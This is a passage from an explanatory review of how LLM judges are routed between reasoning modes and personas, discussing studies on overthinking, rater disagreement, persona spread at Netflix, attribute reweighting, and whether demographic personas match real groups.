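Much of RACER's success may come from recognising subject matter. Maths and code, where reasoning helped most, make up 48% of RewardBench. A rule that turned on reasoning for anything containing an equation or a program might do nearly as well, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison. A company that only checks chatbot replies for insensitivity would have no cue this obvious, but it might not need a router, since the commercial judge at Netflix did slightly better without reasoning on three of four tasks.

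### Stopping a model that reasons too long

A router can also let a model start reasoning and then decide when to stop it. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In their hardest benchmark, HiToM, characters move an object between containers and leave the room at different times. A question can be about where Sophia thinks the object is, or about what one character thinks another thinks, in chains of up to four people.

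Raising OpenAI's o3 from its lowest reasoning effort setting to its highest lowered its accuracy on these stories from 83.8% to 69.3%. Qwen3-8B scored 55.8% without thinking and 48.1% with it, but 70.6% when the researchers cut off its thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. On two benchmarks with simpler questions about everyday conversations and situations, o3's effort setting made almost no difference. Limiting Qwen3-32B to 1,000 thinking tokens on one of them raised its score from 71.4% to 72.8%, still no better than the 73.2% it scored without thinking.

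The best limit varied with the model and the benchmark, so Gong and colleagues also tried a flexible rule. When a model was about to write "wait" for the third time, they stopped its reasoning and told it to answer. On HiToM, this raised the score of a 32B model trained on R1's output from 57.1% to 70.1%. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 48.1% to 55.7%, which only matched that model's score without thinking. On the simplest benchmark, the rule changed most models' scores little and lowered one model's score by 3 points.

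Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning suits formal problems but hurts performance on social ones. However, it did the most harm on HiToM, the most formal of their three benchmarks, where the answers follow logically from who was in the room when an object moved. Every question they used also has one answer counted as right, so the study can't show how long a model should reason when people disagree.

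Some of the failures may also have a simpler explanation. The researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, which is about the length of 2,048 tokens of English. In many of these cases, the model may have run out of space before answering. If so, cutting off the reasoning earlier would help just by leaving room for an answer.

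Their results do support choosing between modes. Of the 240 hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly both with and without thinking, 49 only with thinking, and 39 only without it. Choosing the better mode for each question would therefore have scored 61%, compared with 45% for thinking on every question.

### Routing when raters disagree

RACER is rewarded for matching a gold label, so any fault in the label carries over to the reward. Suppose a direct judge calls a chatbot's reply acceptable, a reasoning judge calls it insensitive, and three of five raters said "insensitive". The router learns to use the reasoning judge on similar replies, although many raters may have found both answers reasonable. With a vote this close, five new raters could easily reverse the label, and the router would then learn to use the direct judge.

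The reweighting could make this worse. It gives extra weight to items on which the chosen mode missed the label, because these might resemble the requests users will send later. On a subjective task, raters will have disagreed on many of these items, so matching the label is partly luck and the router's training would give the most weight to its least reliable data.

Other methods train a model to choose its own mode, but they too depend on labels or reference answers that someone has to supply. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) defines *adaptive reasoning* as matching effort to features of the input such as difficulty and uncertainty. *SAIL-RL* (2025) rewards a model for thinking on questions labelled complex and for answering directly on those labelled simple. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) argues that hand-designed rewards for choosing a mode largely reflect the trainer's intentions, and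 adds a measure of how undecided the model is when it chooses. *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark for strategies that switch between modes, checks answers against a reference. Difficulty is also a poor guide on subjective tasks. For example, people easily understand the question of whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, but they still disagree about the answer.

None of these studies reports how a router performs on items on which raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues scored RACER against single labels, and Xiong and colleagues dropped any verdict where two annotators preferred different responses. Wawer and Chudziak did apply their signal, built from five perspectives, to data with disagreement among raters, but they designed it to choose posts for people to read, not to decide when a model should reason.

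RACER's update rule doesn't require the reward r to be 0 or 1, so a developer could improve the method by setting r to the share of raters who gave the same answer as the judge. For the reply with three votes out of five, switching from the direct verdict to the reasoned one would then raise the reward from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain of 0.2 instead of 1. If reasoning takes 9 extra units and λ is 0.05, the gain has to exceed 0.45, so the router would choose the direct verdict. It would still choose reasoning for a reply that all five raters found insensitive and the direct judge had missed. The obstacle is the cost of the ratings. RACER was trained on about 40,000 labelled pairs for its main tests, and five ratings of each would take 200,000 human judgements.

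## Whose way of reasoning should a model adopt?

A model can judge a chatbot's reply while playing a strict compliance officer or an easygoing friend, and may reach a different verdict in each role. At Netflix, Dong and colleagues tested how much the role matters by having one commercial model judge the same items while playing 1,500 different characters.

### One model, 1,500 personas

A *persona* is a described character or outlook that a model is told to adopt while it reasons. Dong and colleagues took their personas from a public role-play dataset. They told the general-purpose model from their earlier tests to reason in each persona's style, write a short rationale and answer yes or no. They then compared the answers with the raters' labels.

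On one sensitivity task, macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best. On title quality, a harder task, it ranged from about 0.33 to 0.65, with scores clustered around 0.45. Since only the persona varied, Dong and colleagues infer that much of the apparent error comes from a mismatch in reasoning style, which a better-chosen persona could correct.

The paper doesn't say which of Netflix's two sensitivity tasks the 0.792 comes from. Without a persona, the same model scored 0.901 on users' queries and 0.622 on generated replies. The best of the 1,500 personas therefore raised the score by about 0.17 if the experiment used replies, but lowered it if the experiment used queries. On title quality, the model scored 0.513 without a persona, so the best persona raised the score but a typical one lowered it.

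The low scores may also have little to do with reasoning style. A persona that flagged almost everything, or almost nothing, as judge A did, would get a low macro-F1 too. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) found signs that strictness affects scores in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, in which three models judged 500 social media posts for hate speech. All three rated posts as more hateful than people did, and the personas that scored best, such as "right-wing" and "not lonely", flagged fewer harmless posts. If the Netflix personas differed mainly in strictness, a company could get much of the benefit by telling its judge to be more or less strict.

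### The proposed router

Dong and colleagues propose training a model to choose its own persona.

1. The model writes reasoning about subjective questions from the viewpoints of thousands of personas.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on this reasoning teaches the model to produce all of these styles.
3. GRPO then rewards the model for choosing a persona that leads to the correct label.

They compare the result to a *contextual multi-armed bandit*. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and sees a clue before each round, such as the time of day. In every round, the gambler sees the clue x, picks a machine a and receives a reward r(x, a), without learning what the other machines would have paid. The aim is to find a rule π for picking machines that will

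maximise average r(x, π(x))

A persona router takes the user's query (the clue), picks a persona (the machine), and receives a reward of 1 if the persona's verdict matches the gold label. Suppose there are two personas and two equally common kinds of query.

| | Questions about illness | Jokes about nationality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic moderator | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| Strict policy enforcer | 70% | 80% | 75% |
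| Router that picks the better persona | 85% | 80% | 82.5% |

Neither persona is better overall, but a router that distinguishes the two kinds of query gains 7.5 points. If the enforcer did better on both kinds, the company could use it for everything without a router.

A gambler has to play some rounds on machines that look worse, in case they are better. Netflix already has gold labels, so its task would be easier. It could run every persona on the same query and score them all, although 1,500 verdicts per query would take a lot of computation.

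Dong and colleagues did not build the router. Their experiment produced the kind of reasoning step 1 requires, but they trained no model on it, so nobody knows whether steps 2 and 3 would work. They expect that an operator could see which persona produced a verdict and retire personas that prove unreliable. They also name unsolved problems, including how to keep harmful or stereotyped personas out of the collection.

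### Could routing recover the spread?

The experiment gives one overall score per persona, like the last column of the table above. These scores don't show whether different personas do well on different items, and a router is useful only if they do. The scores could range from 0.416 to 0.792 even if the same persona were best on every kind of item.

Picking the best of 1,500 personas on the same items also favors personas that got lucky. Suppose the test has 200 items, every persona has a true accuracy of 70%, and each makes its errors independently. The standard deviation of a persona's score is then √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032. The best and worst of 1,500 scores typically lie about 3.4 standard deviations from the average, so they would be about 81% and 59%, a gap of about 0.2 between equally good personas. With only 60 items, the gap would be nearly 0.4, as large as the gap at Netflix.

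Real errors are correlated, because one model writes all the answers and some items are hard whichever persona it adopts. This correlation narrows the gap. If all the personas gave the same answer on half of the 200 items, luck on the other half would produce a gap of about 0.15. How much personas overlap depends on the model. Yang and colleagues measured agreement between personas with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Fleiss' kappa. When they varied one attribute at a time, such as age or religion, alpha was between 0.81 and 0.86 for GPT-OSS-120B but only 0.52 to 0.66 for Qwen3-32B.

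Dong and colleagues don't report the number of items or how much their personas agreed, so readers can't tell how much of the spread was luck. They could find out by choosing the best persona on half of the items and scoring it on the other half. In the example with equally good personas, the winner's score would fall to about 70%.

A router must also choose one persona before anyone knows which will answer correctly. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) therefore treats the accuracy from using the best role for each test question as only an upper limit for automatic selection. With many personas, this limit is almost meaningless. If ten personas each get a question right 40% of the time, independently of each other, at least one of them is right 99% of the time.

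*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with ten personality settings, such as high or low extraversion, created by adjusting its internal activity. For each new question, its persona routing method finds the most similar earlier question and recommends every setting that solved it. The method is scored as successful if any recommended setting solves the new question. On a test of multi-step reasoning, it scored 79%, compared with 54% for the best single setting, but the sample had only 75 questions. The scoring rule also undermines the result, because a real user would receive several answers with no way to tell which was right. The benchmarks had answer keys, so the results are weak evidence about subjective tasks.

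Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) built a working system, PRISM, in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, but it determines only whether to use persona behaviour, not which persona to use.

1. The model invents questions for 12 personas, such as a maths expert and a safety monitor, and answers each question with and without the matching persona.
2. The same model compares the two answers in both orders. The persona wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
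3. A small set of added parameters learns to reproduce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt.
4. A gate learns to predict from the question whether switching on these parameters will help.

The table shows an overall score out of 100 that combines chat quality, factual knowledge and refusal of harmful requests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 71.8 | 79.9 |
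| Matching expert persona in the prompt | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Added parameters, always on | 70.0 | 80.5 |
| PRISM, with the gate | 73.5 | 81.5 |

Matching the expert persona to the question barely helped Qwen and made Mistral much worse, while the gate improved both. For Qwen, the gate switched on the added parameters for about 6% of factual questions and roughly three quarters of safety prompts. The router proposed at Netflix would likewise need the option of using no persona. However, none of these benchmarks tests whether a model agrees with people who disagree among themselves, and a language model graded the chat answers.

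### Perceiving and weighing

Two judges can disagree about a response because they see different things in it or value different things. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes. *Perception* is how a judge compares two responses on single attributes such as clarity, detail or empathy, and *prioritisation* is how much each attribute counts towards the verdict.

They gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each judge picked an overall winner and also said which response had more of each of 87 attributes. The researchers asked about every attribute separately and in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls to the models. They then fitted a formula that predicts a judge's verdict from its attribute judgements:

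probability of preferring A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here each d records which response has more of an attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, b allows for a general lean towards A or B, and σ turns the total into a probability, as in DPO. Suppose response A is more detailed, B is more concise, and d is +1 when A has more of an attribute and −1 when B does. With b = 0, a judge that weights detail at 1.0 and conciseness at 0.4 gets a total of 0.6 and prefers A with 65% probability. If the weights are swapped, the judge gets −0.6 and prefers A with 35% probability, although it perceives the same differences.

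Cao and colleagues found that judges mostly agreed about the attributes of responses, even when they chose different winners. After excluding two judges that were heavily influenced by the order of the responses, the researchers found that pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute judgements when they chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different ones. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found plan A more insightful.

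Judges disagreed more than the average suggests on attributes that matter a lot. When they chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The figures also exclude comparisons if a judge changed its answer when the response order was swapped, which probably removes many of the closest calls. So some disagreement over winners is disagreement about what the responses are like.

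How judges weigh attributes still matters when they perceive those attributes the same way. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges had at least 20 clear attribute judgements in common and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Across all pairs of responses, the 21 judges disagreed about 26% of the time, so judges who agree on the attributes seem to disagree less often about the winner.

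*Reweighting* uses this to change a judge's verdicts without retraining it. The attribute judgements stay fixed, and the researchers fit new weights to the labels of whatever standard they want the judge to follow. On held-out pairs, this raised average agreement with the labels from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from one dataset in which differences in style are almost enough to predict the label, but the other 16 gained 3.99 points on average. Reweighting beat fine-tuning for all four judges tested when there were 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning did better for three of them with all the training labels, perhaps because it can also change the attribute judgements.

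The method takes many more calls than a single verdict, but a company wouldn't need all 87 attributes. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest of those four judges, reached 68.6% using only the six attributes with the largest weights, compared with 69.5% using all 87 and 63.8% without reweighting.

The best weights depend on whose labels they are fitted to. In one dataset, people or models tended to prefer the wordier response, while in another the preferred response tended to be less wordy. Even if a judge measured wordiness perfectly, somebody would still have to decide whether to reward or penalise it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that better perception doesn't settle whose standards a judge should follow, and they recommend that developers specify which attributes to prioritise and how to resolve trade-offs between them. Reweighting shows these choices as a list of numbers, whereas a persona such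 as "strict policy enforcer" leaves the weights to the model.

### Do personas judge like the people they describe?

If the only aim is to match Netflix's labels, a persona doesn't have to be realistic. "A retired nurse from Italy" could be a useful prompt even if retired Italian nurses would judge quite differently. Realism matters when a persona represents real people. *LLMRouter* (2026) describes a router that learns which language model to use from the verdicts of DeepSeek-V3.1 playing a series of characters, including a 71-year-old retired nurse from Italy. A router trained this way can suit real users only to the extent that the characters resemble them.

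The most direct test is *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), in which 23 open-weight models rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. Each model rated the texts first without a profile and then as a member of a group, such as women or Black people. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the five ratings with the actual ratings by people from that group. The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they are at opposite ends of the scale.

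Without a demographic profile in the prompt, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters. For models trained to follow instructions, adding a profile made little difference on average, but it improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others. On offensiveness, telling these models to answer as a Black person lowered their match with Black raters by 0.074, which is like moving 30% of the probability one step further away on the scale. The match fell by 0.035 for both women and Asian raters, and by 0.087 for Black women.

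The next table shows why. On a scale from 0 to 1, it compares how much a group's ratings really differ from the average rater's with how much the profile shifted the instruction-following models' ratings.

| Group | Task | Real difference | Shift from the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | Offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| White | Offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
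| Asian | Politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the profile exaggerated the difference by about half. Women rated almost exactly like everyone else, yet the models treated them as more easily offended. For Asian raters judging politeness, the profile shifted the models' ratings in the wrong direction. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profiles trigger a stereotype about each group. In *base* models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, however, they found that profiles improved the match for every group. Each text had only about six ratings in total, so the results are more reliable as averages over many texts than as estimates of one group's opinion of a single text.

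Personas exaggerate group differences in surveys as well. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models predict real survey respondents' answers from their demographic details. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar details. On questions about American social attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time and the best model matched it. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the table scored 38.8% and the best model 27.7%. People's political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in their real confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

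The best evidence for using models comes from a different task, estimating a group's opinion. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. They checked the estimates against direct ratings by at least 50 members of the group for each of 120 comments. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. The model also did better than individual human raters who tried to estimate the group's opinion, including members of the group.

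However, a model can easily match or beat a few ratings as an estimate of a group's opinion. If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, one woman's yes or no has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the average of four women's answers has an error of 0.06. A model whose estimate is off by 24 points does about as well as the four women's average. Amin and colleagues also found that errors grew as groups became narrower or less common, and members of these groups are the hardest to recruit. Turning on a model's reasoning could also make the estimates worse, especially for non-binary people, because the model shifted to applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would object. Ni and colleagues suspected a similar problem when R1 treated every rater as applying the guideline the same way.

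These findings are compatible because Amin and colleagues asked about a group's average, while the other two studies had models answer as a member of a group. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also found that models asked for probabilities reproduced the overall spread of Americans' answers quite well but failed to predict individuals. A company that wants to know how a group would react should therefore ask the model for an estimate and check it against some real ratings. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses such ratings to correct a model's estimates, and collects more ratings from the groups for which the model does worst. If the company uses personas, it should try several wordings, since *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways to describe a persona and warns that results can depend on the choice.

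### Whose standard should apply?

Suppose 60 of a company's 100 customers find a chatbot's joke insensitive and 40 find it funny. The company could apply one authority's labels to everyone. If its guideline forbids the joke, the correct label is "insensitive", even for the 40 who find it funny. This approach makes sense for rules that a company has to apply consistently and defend in public.

The company could also serve each user's own standard and tell the joke only to the 40 people who would enjoy it. In principle, this could satisfy all 100, but the company would have to learn what each of them likes. *PersonalizedRouter* (2025) applies the idea to choosing between language models, by learning from users' past queries and feedback. Individual standards suit film recommendations better than public comments, because a moderator must delete a comment or leave it up for everybody. Some users,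 such as those who enjoy harassing others, may also have standards that a company shouldn't serve.

Or the company could show several views. It might tell an editor that about 40% of customers would enjoy the joke, give the main reason on each side and let the editor decide. This preserves the disagreement, but it is impractical when a chatbot writes thousands of replies an hour.

A router rewarded for matching one set of labels does only the first of these, no matter how many personas it can choose from. Like RACER, it would learn to favour whatever matches the gold label, so on similar jokes it would avoid a persona that reasons like the 40 customers who find this one funny. The persona that scored 0.792 at Netflix may simply be the one whose outlook best matched the raters and their guideline.

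Changing the reward would change whose standard the router learns. To serve an individual user, the reward would have to compare each verdict with that user's judgement. To show several views, it would have to compare the predicted split of judgements with the recorded split, as in the training that Lu and colleagues tested.

Neither change would settle who should have a say. Amin and colleagues note that people need to take part in some decisions that affect them, even where a model could estimate their opinions more accurately than a small survey could. A community could reasonably object to a moderation rule based on a correct prediction of its views, because nobody had asked its members.
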